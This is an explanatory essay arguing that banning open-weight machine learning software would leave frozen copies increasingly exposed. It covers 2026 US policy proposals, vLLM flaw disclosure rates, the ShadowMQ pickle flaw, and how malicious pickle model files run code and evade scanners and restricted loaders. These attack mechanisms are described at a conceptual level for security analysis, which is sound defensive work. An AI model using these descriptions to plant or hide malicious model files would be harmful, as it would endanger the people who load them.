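# Security decay of machine learning software removed from official channels by a ban

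## What official distribution provides and what a ban would remove

Security decay is the loss of safety over time in software whose known flaws nobody repairs and whose new copies nobody checks. It is the basis of one argument against banning machine learning software. If a law removes models and the programs that run them from the sites that publish and maintain them, the maintainers stop work and the checked downloads disappear, but people who already have copies keep using them. Attackers keep finding flaws in those copies, and anyone who wants a new copy has to get it from an unofficial source. Users therefore become easier to attack the longer they keep the software. If the ban was meant to make people safer, this harm may count against it.

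How well the argument works depends a lot on the kind of ban. Some policies called "banning open models" would cause hardly any security decay, and at least one would cause a great deal. The difference comes from what the official sites normally do for users.

### From publisher to user

A machine learning model is, physically, a large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, which engineers call weights, and they determine what the model outputs for a given input. A model is open-weight when anyone can download its weights and run it. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a popular example. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the Qwen family has passed one billion downloads, and developers use it as the base for roughly 40% of the new derivative models on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing model files. (A derivative is a model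 that someone makes by adapting an existing one.)

An official channel is a place where an accountable publisher posts and updates files. It can be the publisher's own release page, a model hub such as Hugging Face, which hosts model files for download, or a package registry, which does the same for program code. For example, a small travel company that wants to run a Qwen model on its own machines to answer customers' questions can download the weights from Alibaba's own account on a model hub. The company then knows who published the file and whom to contact if something is wrong with it.

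Besides storing a model file, the hub can run a scanner that checks it for dangerous content before anyone loads it. This matters because files in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a user opens them. If a bad file gets past the scanner and someone reports it, the hub can withdraw it. That protects later visitors, but it doesn't help people who have already downloaded the file unless someone also tells them.

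Careful companies also check model files themselves. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it validates model files with cryptographic hashes and permits only secure file formats (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint. The company normally gets the correct fingerprint for comparison from the publisher, through the same official channel, so its own check depends on that channel staying available.

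A weights file does nothing by itself. To use it, the travel company also needs a framework, a general software library for building and running models, of which PyTorch is the best known. It will probably also want an inference server, such as vLLM or Ollama, which loads the model and answers requests to it. Like other software, these programs have bugs, and because an inference server accepts requests over a network, a bug in it can give an outsider access to the system. The maintainers publish patches to fix these bugs. They also publish security advisories, which describe a flaw and list the affected versions, usually under a number in the public CVE catalogue. Attackers read advisories too, so an advisory published without a patch could help them.

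Weights and programs therefore age differently. A weights file that the company downloaded in March is the same file in November, and most of the new danger comes from downloading another copy from a doubtful source. People do discover new ways to trick an old model, however, and a publisher may respond with retrained weights. The framework and the server become more dangerous even when unchanged, because the public list of their flaws keeps growing. The travel company runs the same PyTorch that a hospital may use to read scans, so a law against maintaining PyTorch would harm the hospital too. A law against one family of weights would still allow PyTorch to be maintained.

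### Four kinds of ban

One kind of ban covers hosting and publishing, so that a hub or a developer may no longer offer the files. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, defends something close to this for models that have failed a mandatory safety assessment. He argues that people have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of these. This is his answer to the usual objection that weights spread around the world within minutes of release.

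Such a ban removes the known publisher, the scanner, the reference fingerprint and the withdrawal of bad files. New copies of the model therefore go unchecked, but the framework and the server are unaffected, and their maintainers keep issuing patches. The security decay could spread to the server without any legislator intending it, if the maintainers of an inference server deleted the code that supports the banned model family on their lawyers' advice. Anyone who kept the model would then have to stay on the last version able to run it, and would miss every later patch.

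A ban on business use forbids firms or agencies to run certain models but leaves the files where they are, so it should cause little decay. It may even reduce the number of people at risk, because organisations that obey will delete copies that could otherwise be attacked. But organisations that don't know they have a copy won't delete it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from, which makes it far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. In August 2026, 60% of its American requests, counted in tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Such data leaves out copies on private servers, however.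 A ban on business use does at least leave patches available for the software running copies that organisations don't know they have.

If the law forbids possession, the effect on security depends on how many people comply. People who delete their copies no longer face this risk, but those who keep them have a reason to hide them, so they are less likely to report a tampered file or call for help after a break-in. A possession ban also stops hubs from offering the files, since they may not hold them. Each surviving copy is therefore probably less secure than it would be under a hosting ban, but there may be far fewer surviving copies, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

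The argument applies best to a ban on maintaining the software itself, which would stop people from working on frameworks and inference servers or releasing new versions. Patches would then end for everyone, including the hospital, while attackers could keep studying the public code. Programmers in a country without the ban might maintain a separate copy of the code, called a fork, but users would have to decide whether to trust people they had never heard of. Legislators could prevent much of this with a maintenance exception that lets security fixes continue for copies already in use. Some earlier bans on other technology had such an exception, at least for a while.

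A single law could of course combine several of these.

### Where proposals stood in late 2026

The American debate has been about Chinese weights, and mostly about who may use them. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to licensing rules. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), that step would have effectively barred US companies from the laboratories' models unless they had a licence. Of the ideas officials have floated, this is the closest to a ban on hosting. Hugging Face, a US company, might well have had to stop offering the listed laboratories' files, depending on the terms.

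The question came up again in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. It approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of an American one, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government could impose sanctions. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on July 24 that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. He added that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions, including on open weights. If the Chinese government stopped Alibaba from publishing abroad, the travel company would lose its known publisher even without an American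 ban.

Industry replied the same day with an open letter defending open-weight models, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed it, but Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did not. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement Anthropic published on July 27. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports his argument that a US ban on the use of Chinese models would miss its target "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Amodei opposes a blanket ban but leaves room for restrictions. SiliconANGLE notes that he wants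 safety testing for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.

The restrictions that followed are narrower than those discussed in July. Senator Tom Cotton had already asked the Commerce Secretary to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese models. According to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, he argued that the weights might contain backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger) and that audits give limited assurance. In October, the public learned of a Department of Homeland Security order that bans the Chinese developer DeepSeek from the systems of civilian federal agencies. According to The Blaze's *Homeland Security just BANNED this popular AI from the government* (2026), the agencies must also remove third-party software that connects to DeepSeek, but private individuals and businesses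 may still use DeepSeek.

On November 20, two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report with 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, they want the government to prohibit Chinese-developed models in federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Congress has enacted none of the recommendations. The chairmen did not establish that any of the three companies they examined had suffered a cyberattack or a leak through a Chinese model. They also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a record of which models and components are inside a system, which would counter security decay because operators who know what they are running can patch or remove it.

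The administration may do less than the chairmen ask. In November, three people told Reuters that officials were considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage such use without new restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The law is one reason for caution. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, thinks an outright ban on freely available models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech.

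None of these US proposals is a total ban. The DeepSeek order and the November recommendations restrict use by government and certain businesses. A private person could still download Qwen under them, Hugging Face could still host and scan it, and everyone would still get PyTorch's patches. The security decay argument therefore doesn't apply to the House recommendations.

### Proposals to halt AI development

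Some proposals go much further, out of worry about extinction rather than about China. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) as example treaty language for governments that want to stop anyone from building such AI. The team calls many of the agreement's numerical thresholds guesses and expects negotiators to change the details. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development by limiting computing power.

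A halt of this sort targets future models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) starts from the fact that nobody can recall weights after their release. Existing models would therefore stay in circulation unless governments also restricted hosting or possession, and some would remain even then.

Depending on its wording, a halt to AI development could cause almost no security decay in frameworks or could amount to a ban on maintaining them. A cap on computing power alone would not stop a PyTorch maintainer from using a laptop to fix a bug in the code that reads files. A halt that also restricted research or tools could stop such work. Security fixes and changes that speed up training are made in the same codebase and often ship in the same release, so a rule against the speedups would also stop the fixes unless it included an exception. Even if patching remained legal, frameworks would probably lose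 some funding over time, because much of it comes from companies that build new models and would no longer be allowed to.

### Who has made the argument

None of the prominent contributions to the 2026 debate appears to make the security-decay argument in full, though a less prominent one may. Parts of the argument are easy to find. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) begins from the fact that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that copies are hard to trace.

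J.P. Schnapper-Casteras, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, comes closer. He wants Washington to "secure that ecosystem, not sever parts of it", and he asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on local servers, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. But he treats these as questions of legal scope and doesn't consider what condition the local server would be in two years later.

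MacCarthy, on the other side, counts driving models underground as a gain, because ordinary companies would find them as unattractive as anything else on the dark web. He is probably right about most ordinary companies, but he leaves out the people who would keep their copies anyway, and the security-decay argument is about them. That argument must show that the remaining copies will become more dangerous to the people who run them, as well as that copies will remain, and neither side has supplied that step.

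## How unpatched machine learning software becomes easier to attack

Suppose the travel company stops updating vLLM, the inference server that runs its Qwen model. Researchers keep finding and publishing flaws in vLLM, many of which were already in the company's copy when it stopped updating.

### How a flaw becomes public

A researcher who finds a flaw in vLLM normally reports it to the project in private. According to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, a designated team assesses the report, works on a fix with the maintainers and drafts an advisory. The project then releases the fix and the advisory together. Under vLLM's security policy, some organisations that ship the software may get a private warning, typically a few days earlier, so that they can release their fixes at the same time. At first, only distributors of open source operating systems were eligible for these warnings (Sidhpurwala,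 *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, 2025). The maintainers of an unofficial fork would probably learn of a flaw only when the advisory was published, at the same time as attackers.

Releasing a fix together with a description of the flaw works well for people who can update. Before the release, attackers have to find the flaw themselves. Afterward, they can read about it, but users can install the fix the same day. Users who can't update still have the flaw, and the description makes it easier to exploit.

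A patch shows attackers which lines of code were wrong, and maintainers usually add an automatic test that triggers the old flaw, to make sure it doesn't come back. In March 2026, the project disclosed a flaw that let outsiders make a vLLM server fetch pages from inside a company's private network. vuln.today's *Vllm*, a database page on the project's flaws, notes that the advisory and the tests both contained a working attack. Attackers could then copy it and use it against anyone still running an affected version.

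Fixing flaws without announcing them wouldn't protect people running old versions. They wouldn't know they needed the update, and attackers could still find the flaws by comparing the old code with the new.

Even maintained software can face a public exploit before a fix is released. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* includes a flaw in vLLM 0.19.0 that lets outsiders disrupt the server. An exploit was public while the fix was still waiting for approval.

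### Why inference servers are the most exposed part

Unlike a framework, an inference server has to accept requests from outside. By default, vLLM requires no password, so anyone who can reach the server over a network can send it requests.

Inference servers are also attractive targets because they handle customers' data and often hold credentials for other systems. Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks, reports in *ShadowMQ* that an intruder could steal secrets, move on to other internal systems, or install programs that mine cryptocurrency on the server's graphics processors. Those processors are expensive, so stolen time on them is worth money even if the data is not.

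In February 2026, the vLLM project disclosed a flaw that an attacker can exploit by sending a server a link to a malicious video. According to GitLab's description, the server's model must accept video, but the server needs no unusual settings. One of vLLM's error messages reveals a memory address. Operating systems shuffle these addresses to make attacks harder, so the leak undoes that protection. The video then overflows a block of memory in the library that decodes it, which lets the attacker run any command on the machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists the affected versions as 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. The first fix was incomplete, and in June the project disclosed another place where the same kind of address leaked.

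Setting an access key may not protect an old copy. NixOS's *vLLM* lists a flaw, rated Critical, that let people use the server without its owner's key. The flaw affected versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, so it existed for most of the project's history before anyone published it.

Oligo searched the internet for the fixed sequence of bytes that opens a connection in ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. It found thousands of open connection points sending unencrypted data. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in daily use, but Oligo doesn't give an exact count or say what share they made up. Because other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ, the search shows that there are inference servers that outsiders can reach, but not how many.

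Attackers don't need to know much about AI to exploit these programs. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for software related to language models. Code injection, in which an outsider's input runs as code, was the most common flaw, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding saved objects from data that an attacker may have written) had 22 each. The study found no coding weakness unique to language models. People who already break into old web software could probably reuse much of what they know.

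### A simple model

Let λ be the number of serious flaws disclosed in a program each month. A copy frozen for t months has about λt known flaws. A fork that applies each patch after a delay of d months has about λd, however old it is, because it fixes flaws as fast as new ones are disclosed.

vLLM gives a real value for λ. Count a flaw as serious if its rating is High or Critical, which normally means at least 7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, CVSS. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for vllm in pypi* lists 38 advisories in the year to 21 November 2026, nine of them High. That list has gaps. *vLLM — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, which covers December 2025 to early July 2026, contains six other serious flaws, two of them Critical. Together the lists have 15 serious flaws in about a year, so λ is roughly 1.25 a month.

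vuln.today's list is much longer, with 45 serious flaws from January to October 2026, or 4.5 a month. Part of the difference is a matter of scoring. For example, an attacker can send vLLM an audio file of a few kilobytes that expands until the server runs out of memory. The project's advisory rates this Moderate and vuln.today rates it High.

| Copy | Known serious flaws at λ = 1.25 | At λ = 4.5 |
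|---|---|---|
| Fork that patches after two weeks | about 0.6 | about 2 |
| Fork that patches after seven months | about 9 | about 32 |
| Copy frozen for one year | 15 | 54 |
| Copy frozen for two years | 30 | 108 |

The figures for frozen copies are too high because the model assumes every newly published flaw was already in the old version, when many flaws are in features the maintainers added later. Suppose the travel company froze its copy at version 0.11.2, released on 20 November 2025. At least eight of the 15 serious flaws published over the following year were in that copy, according to the version ranges in the public records. The number may be higher, since several records don't give a starting version.

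A better estimate is therefore pλt, where p is the share of newly published flaws that the frozen version already contains. In this example p is at least about one half, but it looks lower in vuln.today's longer list. That list has 34 serious flaws from September and October 2026, 14 of which have a stated first affected version. For 10 of the 14, that version is 0.18.0 or later, so only four would be in the company's copy. If that share held for the whole list, about 1.3 of the 4.5 flaws a month would affect the company, which is much closer to the estimate from the shorter lists.

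Counts for real old versions also rise more slowly than λt. *vllm vulnerabilities*, a table from the security company Snyk dating from around the end of November 2025, lists two High-severity flaws in the new version 0.11.2, neither of which had a fixed version. Version 0.11.0, then eight weeks old, had five, and version 0.9.1, from June, had seven, so the count rose quickly at first and then more slowly. In another table, Snyk lists eight serious flaws for vLLM's versions of June 2024 and ten for those of late December 2024, so the older versions had fewer.

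The flaws also vary widely in severity. By their descriptions, eight of the 15 could let an attacker run code. At least four of those eight work only if the attacker controls the repository from which the server loads its model. That is hard to do while people download from Alibaba's own account, but a hosting ban would leave them downloading from strangers' accounts. Four of the other seven flaws mainly crash the server, which would be a nuisance for the travel company but could be worse for a hospital.

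Most known flaws may never be used in an attack. vuln.today gives each one an EPSS score, an estimate of the chance that anyone will exploit it within the next 30 days. None of the 45 scores is above 0.6%, and vuln.today found no public exploit code for most of the flaws. A single unpatched flaw is therefore a small risk, but the combined risk grows with the number of flaws. With 30 flaws at 0.4% each, the chance that attackers use at least one within 30 days is about 11%, if the flaws are independent. The travel company's own risk is lower, because this figure covers an attack on anyone.

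### Copied code and late fixes

Machine learning projects borrow a lot of code from one another, so a flaw in one program may also be in several others. In November 2025, The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* reported one such case, which Oligo calls ShadowMQ.

In 2024, Oligo's researchers examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models. The program received messages through ZeroMQ using a function called `recv_pyobj()`, which opens whatever arrives with pickle, and pickle can run code hidden in the data. Llama Stack didn't check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach the connection could send one that took over the machine. Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024 by switching to a format based on JSON, a simple data format that can't carry code in this way.

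Oligo then found nearly identical code in the inference servers vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The affected file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. vLLM and NVIDIA dealt with the flaw in May 2025, seven months after Meta, and Modular did so in June. When Oligo published its report, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

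Meta's patch didn't reach the other projects that the flawed code had spread to, so each had to discover the problem and make its own fix. vLLM moved its users to a newer engine, NVIDIA added a check that the sender of each message knows a secret key, and Modular replaced pickle with a different format. A fork that has diverged from the original faces the same difficulty, because a patch written for the original may no longer work on it.

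Using the lower estimate of λ, a fork that took seven months to apply each serious patch would carry about nine known flaws at any time. Once p is taken into account, that is only slightly better than a copy frozen for a year. But ShadowMQ is only one case, and the delay was long partly because the other projects didn't know about the flaw until Oligo told them. A fork whose maintainers read vLLM's advisories every week could patch much faster.

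It could do so only while somebody is still writing the advisories. If a ban stopped vLLM's own maintainers, a fork would have no patches to copy, and its volunteers would have to write them all. The public list of flaws might stop growing, which would make the software look safer than it is. Researchers would have no obvious place to report flaws, and attackers would have no reason to report them. Oligo uses the term "shadow vulnerabilities" for known flaws that have no CVE number. There could be many of these after a ban on maintenance, and λt wouldn't include them.

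If programmers in another country maintained a fork of the banned software, their patches would protect anyone willing to use the fork. Attackers would also learn about flaws in the unpatched copies from the fork's security advisories, because the two would share most of their old code.

### Faster discovery

The rate λ can change, and it seems to have risen in 2026. vuln.today lists 11 serious vLLM flaws from January to early July and 34 from 12 September to 26 October. People may be finding more flaws by using language models to search the code, but the database doesn't give a cause. Part of the increase comes from the timing of publication. Ten of the 34 entries are dated 25 October, and the maintainers had already fixed five of those ten in version 0.24.0, which also fixed flaws published in early July. New features explain some of the others. Several of the autumn flaws are in a component,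 written in the programming language Rust, that the November 2025 version of vLLM didn't have.

If AI does speed up discovery, it will affect frozen and maintained copies differently. Suppose people find flaws three times as fast. A frozen copy then collects known flaws three times as fast, because nobody is patching it. A maintained copy would carry 3λd known flaws if the delay d stayed the same, but the same AI tools can help maintainers write and test patches. If maintainers cut d to a third, their copy carries no more known flaws than before.

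AI systems might also help attackers turn a patch into a working exploit. People who can update would then have less time to do it. Attackers could also use more of the publicly listed flaws against people who can't update, including some that nobody would previously have bothered to exploit.

AI could weaken the security-decay argument. If it makes patches easy to write, three volunteers might be able to maintain a fork that used to need a company. Users would still have to trust the volunteers, and the volunteers would still need to be legally allowed to do the work.

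### What might keep old copies safe

A frozen copy doesn't gain new bugs, so the number of flaws left to find is limited. Suppose it contains N serious undiscovered flaws, and people find a fraction r of the remaining ones each month. After t months the number of known flaws is N(1 − e^(−rt)), which levels off as fewer remain to be found. With invented values of N = 50 and r = 2.5%, discovery starts at 1.25 flaws a month, and 23 are known after two years, compared with 30 if the rate stayed constant (λt). If AI doubled r, about 35 would be known after two years. Faster discovery makes the total approach 50 sooner but can't push it above 50.

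Staying on an old version also avoids flaws introduced in newer ones. At least four of the serious flaws published in September and October 2026 existed only in vLLM 0.22 and 0.23. A company still running version 0.11.2 never had these flaws and needed no patch for them, while a company that installed every update had them until it moved to 0.24.

The security of old code depends on everything around it staying the same. PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off certain checks on incoming data by default, so a malicious request could corrupt the memory of a vLLM server that used it. But one of vLLM's fixes against malicious model files doesn't work on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, according to Ecosyste.ms. Someone who wants to keep vLLM frozen therefore has to choose between a newer PyTorch that may break it and an older one with known flaws.

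A copy that its owner believes is frozen may still change. Operators can set vLLM to load a specific version of a model that they have reviewed, but in June 2026 the project disclosed that vLLM could still fetch some of the model's code and weights from the latest version online. Someone who took over the model's online repository could therefore change a company's system even if nobody at the company touched it.

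Software can get safer with age, but only if someone patches it. When maintainers repair each flaw that people find, and don't add new ones faster, fewer are left for attackers, and the oldest parts of the code may become the safest. In a frozen copy, a flaw remains even after it is widely known. New code may also be attacked less at first, while attackers learn how it works. A frozen copy gets this protection only once, whereas a program that changes every few weeks keeps giving attackers something new to learn.

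An old copy is safest on a machine with no network connection. Many of vLLM's serious flaws require the attacker to send the server a request, so a researcher who summarises documents on an isolated computer could probably use the same unpatched version for years at little risk. The main remaining danger is files the researcher brings in. For example, vLLM versions before 0.28.0 could run code hidden with one type of model even when the user had told the program to refuse such code.

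Restricting a server to an office's own computers does not fully protect it. Before version 0.32.0, vLLM's default settings let a malicious web page open in an employee's browser send requests to a vLLM server on the office network and read the answers. The project rates the flaw's severity as Low because an attack requires a careless click and exposes little more than the model's output.

The travel company can't take its server offline, because customers have to reach it. It could put another program in front of vLLM that checks who sent each request and rejects suspicious ones. That would block many of the attacks described here, as long as somebody keeps that program up to date.

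## How a model file can run code when it is opened

To exploit a flaw in an old vLLM server, an attacker usually has to reach the server over a network. An attacker who uses a malicious model file doesn't need that access, because the victim puts the file on their own machine. If the file uses Python's pickle format, opening it can run the attacker's program on that machine before the model answers any requests.

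### Pickle's instructions

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object, such as a trained model, to disk. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object rather than a direct copy of it. Python carries out these instructions in order when it opens the file.

A small stack machine inside Python does this work. Its stack is a pile of values, and each instruction either puts something on top or takes the top items off, does something with them and puts the result back. The Python documentation gives the instructions for the pair (1, 2), which are, apart from two that do bookkeeping: put 1 on the stack, put 2 on the stack, replace the two numbers with a pair, and stop. The program that opened the file then receives whatever is on top of the stack.

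Numbers are harmless, but a model also contains objects whose types, or classes, come from a library such as PyTorch. Pickle therefore has instructions that import a class or function by name from the code on the user's computer, and instructions that call it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a help page for users of the site, prints the bytes of a file that stores one object of a made-up class, `Data`, containing the text "42". Leaving out the bookkeeping, the file works like this:

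| Instruction | What happens | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two text instructions | Add the names `__main__` and `Data` | `__main__`, `Data` |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Takes both names off and imports the class `Data` from the running program, which Python calls `__main__` | the class `Data` |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty list of arguments | the class `Data`, no arguments |
| NEWOBJ | Takes both off and creates an object of that class | blank `Data` object |
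| EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty table of properties | blank object, empty table |
| Two text instructions | Add `important_stuff` and `42` | blank object, empty table, `important_stuff`, `42` |
| SETITEM | Puts the two texts into the table as a name and its value | blank object, filled table |
| BUILD | Copies the table into the object | finished `Data` object |
| STOP | Hands the object to the program | |

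The file contains the name of the class, `Data`, but not its code. As Hugging Face points out, a pickle file can only refer to functions and classes that already exist on the machine. This limit offers little protection, because Python comes with functions that run any text as a program.

Another instruction, REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments off the stack and calls the function. This has legitimate uses, and *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one in a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. When someone saves the model, the pickle file records a call to the library's function for reading weights, and Python makes that call when someone opens the pickle file. But the stack machine will call any function the file names, so an attacker can name one that runs commands. The model may still load and work normally afterwards, so the victim may notice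 nothing. Researchers have found files on Hugging Face that collected details of the victim's system, stole credentials or gave an outsider remote control of the machine.

### How common pickle still is

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories on Hugging Face, the folders in which publishers keep a model's files. All dated from July 2025 to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, 9,544 in total. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

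Hugging Face's scan had labelled 5,840 of the files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The other 685 had no valid scan result. About a third of the files with a result carried a warning. Qin and colleagues inspected all the "unsafe" files and all those without a result, and found nothing malicious. This inspection didn't cover the files labelled "safe" or "caution".

The share is much higher when older models are included. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues surveyed 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle in 44.9%. They relied on file extensions, which overstates the share a little. Qin and colleagues found that 580 of 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle didn't use it. Most of the gap between 44.9% and 9.3% probably comes from the age of the models, although some publishers may have removed pickle files since 2025. The higher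 figure could be the better guide after a ban, because the copies in circulation would be of models published before the law.

### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader runs pickle instructions but lets them import only the names on an approved list. PyTorch has had one, the weights-only unpickler, since version 1.13, and has used it by default since version 2.6. Someone whose software is frozen at version 2.5 has to know it exists and turn it on.

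The loader stops ordinary attacks well. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious files, but it also blocked 95 of 252 harmless ones, because many harmless models use functions from libraries that aren't on PyTorch's list. Among 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 219 had at least one file that the loader couldn't open with its default settings. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

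PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, tries to fix this by making a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code, works out which classes and functions a harmless model made with that library would need, and allows only those. Making a list typically takes about 14 seconds. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files but failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless ones. Of these, 44 were versions of YOLO, a popular family of models for recognising objects in images. Many of the YOLO models failed because the files and the library used different names for the same piece of code. One speech model failed because it needed a class from an earlier version of its library.

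When a loader blocks a harmless model, people tend to turn off the loader's protection. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, did this in the library's own code because flair's models wouldn't load otherwise. One of those models has been downloaded more than a million times. So models quite normally come with instructions to disable the protection, or with code that disables it silently. A user who gets a file from a stranger will therefore have trouble telling an honest instruction from a malicious one.

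*SafePickle* (2026), which proposes its own scanner, objects to restricted loaders for a different reason. A restricted loader has to process a dangerous file to check it, so an attack that gets past its list takes effect immediately, whereas a scanner can inspect the file without running it. This difference may not matter much in practice, because a user who believes a scanner's wrong verdict will open the file soon afterwards.

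### Scanners

A scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them and checks the names they would import. ModelScan mainly compares these names with a list of dangerous ones, while Fickling uses a list of approved ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both kinds of list. Hugging Face scans every uploaded file and shows the imported names beside it, but warns that it maintains its lists only "in a best-effort manner".

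A function's name is often not enough to tell whether a file is dangerous. Python's `getattr` function, for example, fetches a part of an object by name. YOLO files use it to find one of the model's own components, but an attacker can use it to reach something harmful. A scanner that flags every use of `getattr` will flag many harmless YOLO models, while one that ignores it may miss an attack.

Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%. These were the same 706 files that they had inspected by hand, so the sample consisted of files that Hugging Face's scan had either failed to process or called unsafe. They then ran a larger test with 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

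| Tool | Files it could scan | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The error rates count only files that a tool could scan, which makes some tools look better than they are. None of the three older scanners could read the pickle data in seven of the malicious files because of where it was stored, so PickleScan's 0% error rate excludes those seven.

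Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, found a more extreme form of the same problem at eBay. They sorted their test files into 135 groups, 70 known to be malicious and 65 known to be harmless. ModelScan was right every time it gave a clear verdict, but it gave one for only 67 groups, and 48 of the groups it couldn't judge were malicious. Another scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all the malicious groups but also 60 of the harmless ones. The files were artificial, so the rates for real models could be quite different. Lan and colleagues also note that a warning about a harmless file isn't always a mistake, since the file may contain something a cautious company would rather not open.

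DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, makes fewer errors because it tracks what a file does with each import. It simulates the file's instructions, putting a placeholder wherever the file would import or call something risky. It then discards the routine steps, about 89% of the text on average, and uses a language model to assess whether the rest only rebuilds a model. For a YOLO file, the remaining text shows that `getattr` fetches a component and that no command or network connection follows.

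This takes about four seconds per file, compared with roughly 0.2 for the older scanners, and the result depends on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano and made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The default is a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, so some of the proposed restrictions on Chinese models could make some users switch. The 0.7% in the table may also be optimistic, because Qin and colleagues assembled the test files themselves.

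### Why the defences need updates

Lists of dangerous names go out of date as attackers find new functions to misuse, and scanners also have bugs. Sonatype, a software security company, reports that PickleScan relied on file extensions and could overlook a malicious file inside a larger archive. PickleScan's maintainer fixed this flaw in version 0.0.22. JFrog's *unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in picklescan* reports three more flaws that let malicious files through. The maintainer fixed those too, but anyone still running version 0.0.21 has none of these fixes.

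*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) reported new attacks that evaded leading scanners. The attacks also evaded PyTorch's restricted loader if the victim had first installed an extra package. The researchers wrote and tested their own patches for the loader and for Fickling, but it isn't clear whether the maintainers of PyTorch or Fickling have released a fix. People with frozen copies would miss any fix.

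One earlier attack hid a harmful pickle inside a harmless one, and scanners missed it because they read only the outer layer. After the researcher published it, maintainers changed their scanners to read the inner layers too. PickleScan, Fickling and PyTorch's loader now catch all five examples that Pradhan and colleagues tested. A scanner that stopped receiving updates before the change would still pass such files as safe, possibly for years, and its user would have no reason to doubt the result.

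Freezing one tool can also leave part of another out of date. DITTO takes its list of harmless names from whichever version of PyTorch is on the user's computer, so a user who updates DITTO but not PyTorch still has the old list. A freeze would affect PickleBall less because it makes its list from the library's source code. If the library never changes, the list doesn't need to change either, unless someone finds a way to combine the allowed functions into an attack.

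### Data-only formats

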